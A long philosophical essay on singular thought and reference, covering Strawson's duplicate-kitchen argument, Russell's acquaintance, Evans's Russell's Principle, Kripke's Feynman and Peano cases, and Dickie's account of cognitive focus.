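Strawson imagines someone very well informed about her own part of the universe. Suppose she knows beyond doubt that there is only one white cup with a chipped handle anywhere near her. There might still be another far away. She can add the table, the street and the city to her description, but the distant region might contain duplicates of those too. In the extreme case, which Openshaw describes, the universe is a sphere whose two halves match perfectly, so even a complete description of everything in general terms would fit two cups. Evans thought that if such a hypothesis were true, our thoughts would still have exactly the objects we take them to have, so the woman's judgement would still be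 about the cup on her table.

There is probably no duplicate kitchen. If there isn't, her long description fits exactly one cup, and it isn't clear what is wrong with saying that she thinks of the cup through that description.

One of two answers open to Strawson's readers is that a person's ability to think about her own cup shouldn't depend on what a distant galaxy contains. This is plausible, and it suggests that something other than the description connects her to the cup even when the description fits, but it doesn't establish what that is. Light from her cup reaches her eyes and light from a duplicate in that galaxy doesn't, so a causal relation would distinguish the two cups just as well as knowledge would.

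The other answer appeals to knowledge. Bill Brewer, in *Experience and Reason in Perception* (1998), counts something as epistemically possible for a person if it is consistent with everything she knows. Nothing the woman knows rules out a duplicate, so for all she knows her description fits two cups. Adding the word "unique" doesn't help, because if there is a duplicate, no cup is the unique one of its kind. For all she knows, then, the new description fits nothing. In *Belief and Experience* (1999), Brewer concludes that only an experience of the particular thing can secure what he calls knowledgeable reference to it.

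This version supports the fourth step, but only because it assumes that thinking of an object requires being able to rule out its rivals. Openshaw finds much the same assumption behind Strawson's argument. Someone who doubts that reference needs knowledge will also doubt this assumption, and will say that a merely possible duplicate doesn't prevent a thought from being about the original. So the duplicate kitchen is strong evidence that general descriptions alone are not enough for reference, but much weaker evidence that reference requires knowledge.

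It also doesn't show that she needs a relation to each object she thinks about. Strawson's solution was to keep the description and add a demonstrative element, as in "the chipped cup around here", which excludes the duplicate because it is somewhere else. Brewer grants that his argument doesn't apply to such impure descriptions, though he thinks a full account of how anyone understands them will lead back to perceptual experience.

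The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* lists the duplication argument among the reasons for believing in propositions that are directly about a thing. Openshaw replies that anchoring thought to the right region doesn't require such propositions. If someone in Los Angeles says "It is sunny", the weather in Los Angeles settles whether the remark is true, though no word in it names the city. He invents a language, Egocentric, with one-word sentences such as "Working", which mention a property but no individual. Its speakers couldn't refer to anything, but they could still make claims about their own surroundings, even if a duplicate region existed.

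Egocentric would be hard to use in a kitchen, because if two identical cups stood side by side, someone who heard "Empty" would not know which to refill. Openshaw does think, on other grounds, that people have singular thoughts. But he is right that the duplicate kitchen shows only that thought needs an anchor somewhere in the thinker's surroundings.

### What Russell meant by acquaintance

Russell defined acquaintance as direct awareness of a thing, without any inference or knowledge of truths in between (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* adds that acquaintance requires an existing object, whereas a judgement can be about something that doesn't exist. Acquaintance isn't a judgement, so it is neither true nor false.

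Russell wanted such a relation because, around 1898, he and G. E. Moore had rejected the idealist view that what the mind knows is somehow its own product. On Russell's early view, to judge is to stand in a relation to a complex that contains the things themselves. He wrote in 1904 that Mont Blanc itself is a component of what we think when we think about Mont Blanc, and that otherwise we would know nothing about it. Gilbert Ryle later explained the idea using Theaetetus, a character in Plato. To wonder whether Theaetetus is sitting, I must already know my "Theaetetus-piece" and my "sitting-piece", and neither piece of knowledge is the answer to a question.

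By 1905 Russell had decided that nobody is acquainted with Mont Blanc. His reasons came largely from his theory of names. A logically proper name, in his terminology, contributes nothing to a sentence except the thing it stands for. He thought that such a name had to pass two tests:

- **Existence.** Nobody who understands the name can doubt that its bearer exists. If "N does not exist" could be true, "N" must be a description in disguise, because otherwise there would have to be a thing for the sentence to say this about.
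- **Identity.** A true identity statement between two such names can't be news to anyone who understands them. George IV wished to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. He did not wish to know whether Scott was Scott. Russell's explanation was that "the author of *Waverley*" is a description and doesn't simply contribute the man.

The cup on the table fails both tests. The woman might be hallucinating it, and she could be surprised to learn that it is the same cup she can see reflected in the window. By 1913 Russell had therefore limited acquaintance to sense-data (the immediate objects of sensation, such as a white patch in the woman's visual field), universals such as whiteness, and logical forms. On this view, the woman can think of the cup only by description, perhaps as the cause of this white patch.

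This theory can handle the duplicate kitchen, because her description contains a sense-datum that her distant twin doesn't share. But it implies that nobody ever has a singular thought about a cup, a mountain or another person. Openshaw comments that this leaves our grasp of ordinary things scarcely better than it was under the doctrine Russell set out to refute.

Most philosophers since Russell have wanted to include cups and mountains among the things we can be acquainted with, which changes the theory a good deal. Russell's acquaintance doesn't come in degrees, and it gives perfect and complete knowledge of its object. On his view, a rational person can never be mistaken about whether she is thinking of a given thing. Once acquaintance extends to cups, the woman can see the same cup twice and think it is two cups, or hallucinate and believe she is thinking of a cup when there isn't one.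 Openshaw argues that we can keep ordinary objects only if we accept mistakes of this kind. That seems reasonable, since people do lose track of things. But Russell's acquaintance looked like knowledge largely because it was complete. A woman who catches sight of a cup may be wrong about its colour, its distance and whether it is full, and it is no longer obvious what she knows just by seeing it.

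### Attention

John Campbell argues that conscious attention to an object gives a person knowledge of what a demonstrative such as "that cup" refers to. Suppose a guest looks at a shelf of twelve cups and tells the host, "That cup is cracked." The host can see the whole shelf and understands every word, but she doesn't know which cup the guest means until she picks it out by eye. She then also knows where to look for the crack.

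Suppose a woman looks at twelve cups on a shelf and thinks about one of them. She sees all the cups, their handles, their front surfaces and the shelf. If seeing a thing is enough for knowing it, she knows all of these, so her knowledge can't explain why she is thinking about only that one cup. Attention narrows down what her thought could be about, though perhaps not far enough. When she attends to the cup she is also looking at its front surface, and something has to make her thought about the whole cup rather than the surface.

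Blindsight offers a way to test whether attention has to be conscious. After damage to the visual cortex, people with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet some can point to an object there when encouraged to. Brewer considers a patient who does this and seems to be referring to the object. Brewer denies that the patient understands any demonstrative thought he may appear to have, since the patient does not know which object it is about. But Brewer insists on this without arguing for it. Someone who thinks that reference needs only a reliable link to the object will say that the pointing shows the patient has one, so the case is unlikely to persuade anyone who hasn't already taken a side.

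Brewer also requires more than attention. For the perceiver's thought to be about the cup and not merely about how things look from her chair, she must grasp that the cup's apparent position depends both on where it is and on where she is. She must be able, at least in principle, to imagine how the cup would look from the door, but she doesn't need a theory of perspective. A perceiver can also single out an object by features other than position. A listener who can't see a wind quintet may single out one instrument by its timbre, as long as he understands that the timbre belongs to something beyond his present experience of it.

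This helps to explain how experience can present an independent thing. It also means that bare awareness of the cup can't explain this alone, because the perceiver contributes a good deal of understanding. Russell thought that knowledge of things comes before such understanding and makes it possible.

### Is knowing a thing a kind of knowing?

The argument works only if knowledge of things is more than knowledge of truths about them. Jaakko Hintikka analysed knowledge of things in terms of knowledge of truths. On his analysis, to know someone is to know of some person that he is that person. This would make the fourth step circular, because knowing the cup would already require a thought about it.

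Duncan resists any such reduction in *Knowledge of things*. He gives the example of sitting in a restaurant and knowing of an avocado-green shirt, a stain on the waiter's apron that looks like Teddy Roosevelt, and the unevenness of his chair's legs. He holds that some knowledge of this sort is awareness of objects and properties and involves no belief: "Seeing isn't believing, but it is knowing." Michael Ayers holds a related view in *Knowing and Seeing* (2019). According to Wimmer's review of the book, Ayers denies that knowledge is a kind of belief and describes it as direct cognitive contact with reality.

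Reductionists begin by asking what a person who knows a thing has that others lack. If the woman's friend has only heard about the cup over the telephone, much of the difference between them consists of truths that only the woman knows, such as exactly where the chip is. She may be able to express some of these only by pointing, as in "it is this shade of white", but they are still truths. If an experience is left over once we have counted all the truths, a reductionist can agree that she had it and ask why we should call it knowledge. Farkas's doubts have some force here, because a category that has to cover both beliefs and bare awareness does start to look like a jumble.

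In *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance*, Atiq (2026) makes this worry specific by listing what many epistemologists expect of knowledge: that it stands in relations of justification, sets a standard of success for other attitudes, grounds norms, and counts as an achievement. Awareness of the cup comes to the woman when she opens her eyes. She has no evidence for it and no rational control over it, so it is hard to see how it could meet all these expectations. Duncan's side has a good answer on justification, since her awareness of the cup is an excellent reason to believe that the cup is there. It is harder to see what she has achieved. Safety doesn't apply directly either, because awareness isn't the kind of thing that can be false.

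Some of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". If she can be aware of the cup without believing anything about it, the fourth step avoids Hintikka's circle whether or not we call that awareness knowledge. But a defender who stops calling it knowledge is left with the claim that reference rests on perception, which many philosophers who see no special role for knowledge would accept.

### The circle

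Suppose that Duncan is right, and that the woman knows the cup simply by being aware of it. Her awareness is still awareness *of the cup*. We wanted to know what makes her judgement about this cup and not the one in the cupboard, and the same question arises about her awareness. If the answer is that she has some further knowledge of the cup, the question comes back again. If the answer mentions only light, position and causes, then these seem to settle what she is thinking about without any help from knowledge. (Dickie, who starts from justified belief, faces a different charge of circularity and has her own reply.)

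Some philosophers reply that the relation is primitive. Russell never analysed acquaintance, but Fiocco (2017) points out in *Knowing Things in Themselves* that he had no analysis to suggest and did not rule one out. Fiocco tries to say more by adapting ideas from Brentano. On this view, a mind is a thing that can be related to other things in a way that lets it consider them. This capacity can be active or passive, much as wax can shape things or take on a shape. When someone imagines a mountain of gold, her mind is active and no such mountain need exist. In acquaintance the mind is wholly passive. It adds no concepts or inner picture, so the thing it is acquainted with must be real, and the nature of that thing determines the features of the mental state.

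This account explains well why acquaintance can't lack an object, but it presupposes the aboutness it is meant to explain. The capacity it appeals to is intentionality itself, and Fiocco says that the relation this capacity makes possible can be explained only in mental terms.

Every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and stopping here would still have two advantages. Names, memories and descriptions could all get their objects from one basic relation, and most people understand what it is to see a cup better than they understand what Carnap meant by a founded relation. Johannes Roessler, in *Perceptual experience and perceptual knowledge*, also defends a primitive link, between experience and knowledge. He explores the idea that we couldn't think of ourselves or others as believing things like "that cup is empty" unless we treated perceptual experience as a source of knowledge. If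 so, a critic can't dismiss the link as a prejudice of common sense and still attribute such beliefs. But even if we can't do without the idea of this link, we may not know how the link works.

The other reply is that the question doesn't arise for perception. Naive realists hold that seeing a cup is a relation to the cup and not a representation of it. A representation can be accurate or inaccurate, so something has to settle what it represents. But gripping is a relation, and when the woman picks up the cup, we don't have to explain why she is gripping this cup and not its duplicate in another galaxy, because this is the one in her hand. If seeing is like gripping in this respect, her judgement can get its object from what she sees, and we don't have to interpret the seeing first.

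This is the better reply, and it breaks part of the circle by explaining how a judgement that can be right or wrong about the cup might depend on a state that is neither. But the cup is also touching the table, and that doesn't make the table aware of it. The relation between the woman and the cup has to be one of awareness, which already includes the directedness we were trying to explain. Fiocco in fact describes acquaintance as both non-representational and intentional.

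In a related complaint, Laurence BonJour says he can't understand how a material object such as a bell tower, at the far end of a complicated causal chain, could literally be part of an experience. Fiocco answers that the tower is part of the experience in the sense that the experience couldn't exist without it. But in that sense the viewer's retinas are presumably part of the experience too, and she isn't aware of them. The difference must be that the experience presents the tower to her, a feature nobody has explained.

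A defender can therefore use knowledge of things to explain reference and representational content if she takes for granted that perception is about things. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how words and judgements get their objects, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know how one physical thing can be about another at all.

### Numbers, the unborn and the dead

Fiocco holds that a mind can be acquainted with anything, including numbers, which we can't perceive with the senses. Russell had already allowed acquaintance with universals, which aren't objects of the senses either. An intuition seems to occur when something outside space or time activates the mind, just as a sensation occurs when something in space does. It is hard to say what this activation could be, because a number can't affect particular people by being near them, as a bell tower can.

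Those who accept the argument may not need such intuitions. Brewer sets arithmetic aside as a different issue, with some justification, because the duplicate kitchen has no counterpart there. Anyone can prove that exactly one number is both even and prime, so "the even prime" can't turn out to fit two things. The second step therefore gets no support from Strawson in the case of numbers, and we can think of them by description. (That still leaves the question of what gives "even" and "prime" their meanings, which a permutation of the numbers would put in doubt.)

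Future people are a clearer case. Someone might now give the name "Inês" to the first child born in Lisbon in 2100, and judge that Inês will speak Portuguese. Nobody can be acquainted with Inês, who doesn't exist yet and has no effect on anyone alive. The theory implies that the judgement is descriptive, about whichever child is born first, and this seems correct. If a different child had been born first, the judgement's truth would have depended on that child instead. The description also has the anchor that Strawson required, because it mentions Lisbon.

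Thoughts about dead people are harder for the theory to explain. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but even people who know too little to describe him uniquely seem to have thoughts about him in particular. Brewer, following Evans, says that someone who learns a name from others understands it through the experiences in which they inform her about its bearer. But those are experiences of a teacher or a book, not of Aristotle. If they count as knowledge of Aristotle, then a person can know a thing by being told truths about it, and it is hard to see how such knowledge differs from knowledge-that. If they don't count, the theory has to treat thoughts about him as descriptive, and it then faces Kripke's objection to the description theory of names.

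## Knowing which thing one is thinking about

Many people who use the name "Aristotle" can say that they mean the Greek philosopher who taught Alexander the Great and not the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. They know which man they are thinking about, although they don't know him the way they know their friends. A theory that requires only this kind of knowledge can allow thoughts about the dead without explaining how anyone could be acquainted with them.

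Russell's wording leaves room for such a theory, since it requires only that someone who makes a judgement know what the judgement is about. In the review *The Reference Book. By John Hawthorne and David Manley*, Kemp (2013) recalls that Russell found the alternative "scarcely conceivable". In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans kept the requirement but looked for a better explanation of this knowledge than acquaintance. He admitted that the difficulty with Russell's Principle "has always been to explain what it means".

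### Telling a thing from everything else

Evans's answer, which Openshaw sets out in detail, is that a person who thinks about an object must be able to distinguish it from all other things. He starts from the idea that each object differs in some way from every other object of its kind. A cup differs from other cups in the place it occupies at a given time, and a number from other numbers in its position in the series. Someone who thinks of a thing as the cup at a particular place therefore thinks of it in terms of what makes it that cup rather than another.

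When the woman in the kitchen thinks "that cup", Evans requires her to know what it would be for that cup to be the cup at a given place, though she needn't have its coordinates in mind. This knowledge is meant to explain a general feature of thought. For example, if she can think that the cup is empty, and she has the concept of being cracked, she can also think that the cup is cracked. On his account, having the concept of being cracked involves knowing what it would be for the cup at any given place to be cracked. If she also knows what it would be for *that cup* to be the cup at that place, she can combine the two to understand what it would be for that cup to be cracked.

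For thoughts based on perception, Evans asks for four things:

- What the woman sees of the cup shapes her beliefs about it.
- She is ready to change those beliefs as she sees more.
- She is able to locate the cup.
- She knows how to find out what kind of thing it is.

Identifying an object by its location requires the ability to find it, but not knowledge of exactly where it is. A man who hears a beetle gnawing inside a beam can decide to track it down before he knows where in the beam it is, because he can follow the sound. Evans compares him to an angler who feels a tug on the line. The object's kind also matters, because its location doesn't always determine which thing someone is thinking about. A cup and the clay it is made of are in the same place, but they are different things, since the clay will still exist if someone crushes the cup.

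Evans adds that the thing that supplies the woman's information must be the same thing she is able to pick out. If it is not, he says, she has no thought of the kind she takes herself to have.

### Photographs and steel balls

Evans was arguing against a simpler theory, which he called the photograph model. A photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera, regardless of what the photographer believes. Pepp, in *Towards a Sensible Bifurcationism*, imagines a photographer who thinks she has taken a picture of the tallest person in Sweden. The person in front of the camera was really that person's twin, who is a centimetre shorter, so the picture is of the twin. According to the photograph model, a thought is likewise about whatever played the right part in causing it, whether or not the thinker could pick that thing out.

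Evans tested the model on a pair of examples about steel balls. In Openshaw's version, Sam visits an exhibition where two balls that look exactly alike hang side by side, rotating. Later he remembers both balls and believes the same things about each. If he now tries to wonder whether *that ball* has gone to Warsaw, he fails to wonder about either one.

In the other example, Sam sees a ball and then suffers a blow to the head that wipes out all memory of his visit. The next day he goes back and sees a different ball, which looks just like the one he has forgotten. Some time later he reminisces about "that steel ball". Evans grants that we are inclined to say Sam is thinking about the ball he saw on the second day, since his memory comes from it. He thinks we are wrong. If someone put both balls in front of Sam, he couldn't say which one he had in mind, and there is nothing else he could do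 to show that it was one and not the other. (He could if he thought of it as the ball this memory comes from, but in the example he has no such thought.)

One of Evans's two reasons for going against the intuition is that he finds it obscure how a mere difference in causes, which need not affect Sam's awareness, could change what Sam is thinking. This reason proves too much, because the women in the duplicate kitchens are aware of no difference either, yet they are thinking about different cups. Evans can reply that each woman is able to reach for her own cup, but then his case rests on what a thinker can do rather than on what she is aware of.

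His other reason comes from his reply to Michael Devitt, who had suggested that what identifies the object is something the thinker once did, such as looking at it, and not anything he could do now. Evans replied that knowing which thing one is thinking of is a capacity, and that whether Sam has a capacity today depends on what he can do today. This is plausible as a claim about knowledge, and it supports the conclusion that Sam doesn't know which ball he saw. But to conclude that Sam isn't thinking about that ball, Evans needs Russell's Principle, which a defender of the photograph model denies. So the amnesia case gives her no reason to change her mind, and Evans himself admits that her verdict is the intuitive one.

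### The waiter, the sheep and the burnt books

Openshaw argues that Evans's conditions are also too strict in ordinary situations. Suppose you walk into a restaurant, see a waiter clearing a table on your left, and wonder whether he is clearing it for someone else. Then you realize the wall on your left is a mirror and the waiter is on your right. While the mirror fooled you, you would have looked for him in the wrong place. Evans's account implies that you had no thought about him of the kind you took yourself to have. But afterwards you would naturally say "I thought he was over there", reporting a mistake about that waiter.

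Evans relaxes his conditions for memory. A man watching sheep on a mountainside sees one cough. He could pick it out again from the rest of that flock, though not from a lookalike across the valley. Evans counts this as enough, because the man wouldn't consider sheep across the valley. But the man limits his search by his own estimate of how far the sheep could have wandered. If it has gone much further than he supposes, he still seems able to think about it, and Evans can't explain how.

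Openshaw's most awkward case for Evans concerns Akira, who has two indistinguishable copies of the same book, one at her office and one at home. Fires damage both beyond recognition, and she replaces them with new copies that look just as the old ones did. She still has a clear memory of the old office copy lying on her desk, but she couldn't recognize it now and would mistake its replacement for it. Evans has to say that her memory no longer lets her think about that copy.

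The people in these examples have lost track of where a thing is or what it looks like, but it is hard to describe this gap in their knowledge without allowing that they are still thinking about the thing. The same is true of the woman who wonders whether the cup she used yesterday, now on a shelf with eleven others like it, had a crack.

### Feynman and Peano

Kripke's examples in *Naming and Necessity* involve much greater ignorance. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman can say only that he was a physicist, and they would say the same of Murray Gell-Mann. They don't think "a physicist" describes only one man, yet they still refer to Feynman when they use the name "Feynman".

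Other speakers have a description that does single someone out, but it singles out the wrong person. Giuseppe Peano is known to most people who have heard of him as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name. Richard Dedekind had them first, and Peano gave him credit for them. If a name stood for whoever fitted the speaker's description, these people would have been talking about Dedekind all along, and "Peano discovered the axioms" would be true when they said it. In fact they are saying something false about Peano. (Philosophers have since used the example in arguments about language models.)

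These cases are strong evidence about names, but Evans's requirement is about thoughts. As Openshaw reports, Evans allowed that we can sensibly describe someone as believing that Feynman was a physicist when she is merely disposed to say so. He thought this left open whether she can think about Feynman in the sense that Russell's Principle concerns. He could therefore accept everything Kripke says about the name and still deny that she can think about Feynman in that sense.

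Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, distinguishes two claims that the older view of Frege and Russell combined. The first is that a speaker's use of a name refers to a thing because she is thinking of that thing. The second is that nobody can think of a thing without some means of identifying it. Together they imply that a speaker must be able to identify whatever she refers to by name. Kripke refuted this implication, but his examples don't show which of the two claims is false. Someone who wants to keep the second claim can say that names refer through a public practice of using them, independently of what their users are thinking. Genoveva Martí, Howard Wettstein and Andrea Bianchi all explain the reference of names through such practices.

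Pepp doubts that practices can do this. On Bianchi's account, a speaker who repeats a name refers to whatever the utterance she is repeating referred to. Pepp imagines a woman who talks by playing back recordings of other people's words. To say something about Bianchi the philosopher, she plays a clip of somebody talking about Bianchi the bicycle company. She refers to the philosopher, even though the person on the recording was referring to the company. Evans's example of the name "Madagascar" also supports Pepp's doubt. A form of the name once stood for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied it to the island, and the name changed its bearer although everyone meant to go on using it as before.

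Perhaps a speaker must join a practice of using a name rather than merely copy its sound, but it is hard to say what joining requires. If a lecturer makes up the name "Peter Jacobsen" to see whether anyone in the hall answers to it, and by luck someone does, she hasn't joined his friends' practice of calling him that. Requiring her to know which practice she is joining would be much like requiring her to know which person she is thinking about. Someone who has heard of several Feynmans may be no better at telling the practices apart than at telling the men apart.

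Pepp therefore keeps the link between names and thoughts but gives up the requirement on thought. Her best example begins with someone who overhears the name "Cicero" without knowing whether it belongs to a person or a place. This person can ask "Who was Cicero?", and a defender of practices will say that the name alone makes her question about Cicero. But suppose she forgets both the name and the conversation. Later she has a nagging sense that she meant to ask about something, and says, "That is something I wanted to ask about." She is no longer using the name, and she has no description that fits only Cicero. If "that" still refers to Cicero, it must be because she is thinking of him, even though she cannot work out whom she is thinking of.

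The example works only if we agree that "that" refers to Cicero. A follower of Evans could also naturally say that she has lost the thought and is trying to get it back. Pepp acknowledges that she has not answered Evans's own defence of Russell's Principle, or shown how thought about a thing is possible without any such requirement. But her argument makes it harder to dismiss Kripke's cases as facts about language alone, because anyone who does so must explain in some other way how an ignorant speaker's words come to refer.

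### A cat that someone takes for a hallucination

A case of ignorance that concerned thought directly would be simpler, but Pepp explains in her paper on bifurcationism why one is hard to find. However little a person knows about Feynman, the person has some trace of him, such as his name or a hazy memory of a lecture. Frank Jackson and others can say that the person thinks of him as the source of that trace, a description that fits only him. Their critics reply that ordinary people, especially children, don't have beliefs about where their memories and the names they use come from. Pepp considers this dispute inconclusive so far.

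To avoid it, she describes a woman who sees a black cat and wrongly believes that she is hallucinating. This woman doesn't believe that anything fits the description "the cat in front of me" or "the cat that is causing this experience". But she seems to be thinking about the cat, and to believe falsely that it doesn't exist. Likewise, a student might learn a good deal about Feynman in a physics class and become convinced that the teachers had invented him.

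Both examples count against the view that whenever we think of a thing, we think of it as whatever fits a certain description, and believe that something fits it. They count less strongly against Evans's view. The woman can say where the cat appears to be, and she would touch it if she put out her hand. The student can distinguish Feynman from other physicists as well as her classmates can. Both are wrong about whether the thing exists, but a person can be wrong about that and still know quite well which thing is in question.

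### Names for people nobody has met

John Hawthorne and David Manley go further than Pepp. In *The Reference Book* (2012) they argue for what they call liberalism, the view that singular thought doesn't require acquaintance of any kind, whether this means knowledge of the object or just causal contact with it.

One argument for liberalism comes from the way we report beliefs. Openshaw illustrates it with a story about the Queen, who wants to give a medal to a spy. She tells her assistant, M, to award it to the best spy on one of six continents. M rolls a die, gets Asia, looks up the file and finds an agent named Bond. M tells the Queen only that she has chosen someone. At the ceremony, which the Queen doesn't attend, M says, "The Queen believes that Bond is a hero." This report seems true. If a true report of that form shows that the Queen has a belief directly about Bond, and such a belief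 is a singular thought, then she has a singular thought about a man she has never heard of.

Names introduced by description raise a similar question. Scholars, for example, use "Pearl Poet" for whoever wrote the fourteenth-century poem *Pearl*. Kaplan considered a case like that of Inês, in which he names the first child born in the twenty-second century "Newman 1". He did not accept that naming the child this way could give him beliefs about that child. He later agreed that such a name refers, but he treated whether one can think about its bearer as a separate question. Evans likewise denied that we can produce new thoughts by a "stroke of the pen".

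A liberal can ask what is missing when scholars gather beliefs under the name "Pearl Poet", argue about them and revise them, just as they do with "Chaucer". Robin Jeshion also rejects the acquaintance requirement, but she replaces it with a psychological one. On her view, we have singular thoughts about someone when we keep a mental file on that individual, and we open such files only on individuals who matter to us. A scholar who has spent years on *Pearl* would meet this condition, but a philosopher who makes up "Newman 1" for an example probably would not.

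### What belief reports can show

Openshaw replies that reports of people's beliefs are a poor guide to which of their thoughts are singular. He imagines a blogger, Alice, who couldn't name any philosophers and writes that all philosophers are wasting their time. Phyllis, a philosopher, reads the post and tells a friend, "Alice believes that I am engaged in a worthless enterprise." Her report is true in some conversations. But if it shows that Alice has a singular thought about Phyllis, then Alice has one about every other philosopher, and anyone with a sweeping opinion has thousands of singular thoughts about strangers. Hawthorne and Manley themselves seem reluctant to accept that conclusion.

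Openshaw explains this by proposing that the standard for applying "believes" is stricter in some conversations than in others. M's claim about the Queen is true by a loose standard, because M's listeners care who is getting the medal, not how the Queen thinks of him. A theory of singular thought needs a stricter standard, which the Queen may not meet. Evans, Christopher Peacocke and Chalmers all draw a similar distinction.

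This is a convincing answer to the argument from reports, but it has a drawback, which Openshaw recognizes. If reports don't show which thoughts are singular, philosophers on both sides lose much of their everyday evidence, and anyone who wants to exclude the Queen needs another reason to do so. Openshaw hopes to find one in the connection with knowledge.

### Learning from other people

That connection makes Kripke's cases look less damaging. The man who can say only that Feynman was a physicist got the name from other people, who got it from people who knew Feynman. What they told him is true, and if they were reliable, he knows it. The people who taught us about Peano were wrong about who discovered the axioms, but they were right that he was a mathematician. Anyone who looks can also find a footnote crediting Dedekind. These speakers can't identify the people they are talking about without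 help, but they are in touch with others who can.

To avoid circularity, a defender has to start from the ability of the chain of informants to give the man knowledge, rather than from what he already knows about Feynman. A critic may then ask why the defender needs to mention knowledge at all, if a causal chain already leads back to Feynman.

An example of Dickie's, which Openshaw takes up, suggests an answer. "Nicolas Bourbaki" is a name under which a changing group of mathematicians published. In the example, two readers of the same books and journals both take Bourbaki to be one man. One is a mathematician who cares only about proofs, and nearly all her beliefs are of the form "Bourbaki proved this theorem". The other is a biographer who has pieced together an entire life in which Bourbaki was born in Lyons and married seven times. Dickie and Openshaw judge that the mathematician is thinking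 about the group and that the biographer is not thinking about anything. The source of their information can't explain the difference, because both rely on the same publications. But readers can reliably learn from those publications who proved what, while they have almost no hope of learning about a marriage from them.

If that is right, the photograph model leaves something out. But one could dispute the verdict on the biographer and say instead that he has many absurd beliefs about a group of mathematicians.

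### How much of the principle is left

These cases rule out both the requirement that a thinker be able to tell the object from everything else and the requirement that she be able to find it. A weaker condition is a version of the channel claim, with the addition that the link through which she could gain knowledge must bear on that object and not equally on others. When Sam remembers two balls that he can't tell apart, nothing in his memory bears on one more than the other, so he can't think about just one of them. After his accident, his memory comes from a single ball, and he can know from that memory that the ball was steel. The weaker condition therefore agrees with intuition about both examples, whereas Evans had to explain one of the intuitions away.

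It also distinguishes two names that the liberals treat alike. Scholars can learn from the poem what the Pearl Poet had read and what dialect he or she wrote in. Nobody can yet learn anything from Newman 1, so thoughts about that child are only descriptive.

A person can meet this condition and still be unable to answer "Which one?", so it is weaker than Russell's words suggest. It is also vague. The Queen could learn about Bond by asking M, but if being able to ask were enough, she would have a link to every spy on file. The link must already be shaping the thinker's beliefs about the object, and doing so reliably enough. Openshaw still calls his version Russell's Principle, and he uses safety to specify how reliable the link must be.

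## Reliable and justified belief as what fixes the object of thought

Openshaw adapts his version from Imogen Dickie's book *Fixing Reference* (2015), in which the link has to justify a person's beliefs about a thing but need not give her knowledge of it. Dickie compares thinking about a thing to focusing a telescope on a star. Once the telescope is focused, the image will match the star unless the astronomer is unlucky, for example because the mirror is dusty or a cloud of cosmic dust lies in the way. Similarly, Dickie holds that a person thinks about a thing when her way of forming justified beliefs will get that thing's properties right unless she is unlucky. Dickie calls this state cognitive focus.

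The woman's beliefs are therefore focused on her cup, not on the lamp or the potter. When she comes to believe by looking that something is white, chipped and empty, the cup will normally have all three properties, but the lamp and the potter won't.

### From truth to justification

Dickie argues for her view from two principles that she takes as given, one about truth and one about justification. Applied to the woman's belief that the cup is empty, the argument runs:

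1. Her belief is about this cup. (This is an assumption.)
2. A belief that something is empty is true if and only if the thing it is about is empty.
3. So her belief is true if and only if this cup is empty.
4. If her belief is justified, she will be unlucky if it is not true.
5. So if her belief is justified, she will be unlucky if this cup is not empty.

Line 2 is hard to deny. Line 4 is more controversial, because some philosophers think a person is justified whenever she has reasoned as well as she could, even if her surroundings badly mislead her. Dickie can reply that it is bad luck to live in such surroundings.

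The argument also has a gap before line 5. Whether someone is lucky depends on what could easily have happened, so line 3 has to hold in those other circumstances too, and it may not. Suppose the woman's host tossed a coin to choose one of two cups, filled it with tea for himself and put the other in front of her. She sees that her cup is empty, and she could not easily have been wrong, since he would have given her an empty cup either way. But if the coin had landed the other way, the cup now in front of her would have been full, and her thought "That is empty" would have been about the other cup. Dickie can reasonably close this gap by considering only circumstances in which the belief comes from the same cup, but this relies on a causal link to the cup, which neither of her two principles mentions.

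Even with the repair, the argument shows only that a justified belief about an object will match that object, barring bad luck. Dickie also needs the converse, that if a person's way of justifying her beliefs is focused on an object in this sense, her beliefs are about that object. Without the converse, the woman's beliefs might be focused on several things at once, and focus would not determine which of them she was thinking about.

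Dickie's argument for the converse therefore has to exclude rival objects. Pepp's *Is Dickie's Account of Aboutness-Fixing Explanatory?* outlines the core of the argument as a dilemma about any object other than the cup. If the rival looks different from the cup, the woman could easily see that the cup is white when the rival is not, so her way of forming beliefs is not focused on the rival. If the rival looks exactly like the cup in every circumstance that matters, it must belong to a duplicate region, causally cut off from ours. But her looking at the cup is a causal process in our region that could take place whether or not another region contained a white cup, so it doesn't rule out circumstances in which the duplicate is missing or blue.

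This works for most rivals but not, as it stands, for things that are connected. Imagine a man watching a wheel on the near side of a wall, with a second wheel on the same axle on the far side. He cares only about whether the wheel he sees is turning. Whenever he sees that it is, the far wheel is turning too, unless the axle has snapped. If a snapped axle counts as bad luck, his belief is focused on both wheels. Since Dickie requires a unique object, the man would then be thinking about neither wheel, which is absurd.

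She could answer that anyone who watches a thing also forms beliefs about where it is, and the far wheel is not where the man thinks the wheel is. This seems right, and it suggests that Evans had a good reason to care about location even if he made too much of it. She could also say that the man would need to rule out a snapped axle if his belief were about the far wheel, but not if it were about the near one. Pepp notices that what a thinker has to rule out may depend on what we suppose her beliefs are about, and doubts that Dickie's argument allows for this.

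### A grapefruit on a table

Dickie's official principle replaces the notion of luck with a more exact condition. It applies to a body of beliefs, which is a group of beliefs that a person treats as about one thing. A body of beliefs is about an object if and only if, for every property F, whatever would justify the person in believing that the thing is F rules out every rationally relevant circumstance in which that object is not F.

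Suppose a woman watches a grapefruit roll across a table and thinks that it is round, rolling and about to fall. For Dickie, what her beliefs are about depends on the kind of justification she lets override the others, which Dickie calls proprietary. Here it comes from looking, because she would trust her eyes if a friend in the next room told her that the thing was a cube. For beliefs expressed with names, Dickie thinks the overriding justification comes from listening carefully to what other people say. Heck, in *Cognitive Hunger*, doubts that people always have one source of justification that overrides the rest, but thinks Dickie's principle needs only a source that is characteristic of each kind of belief.

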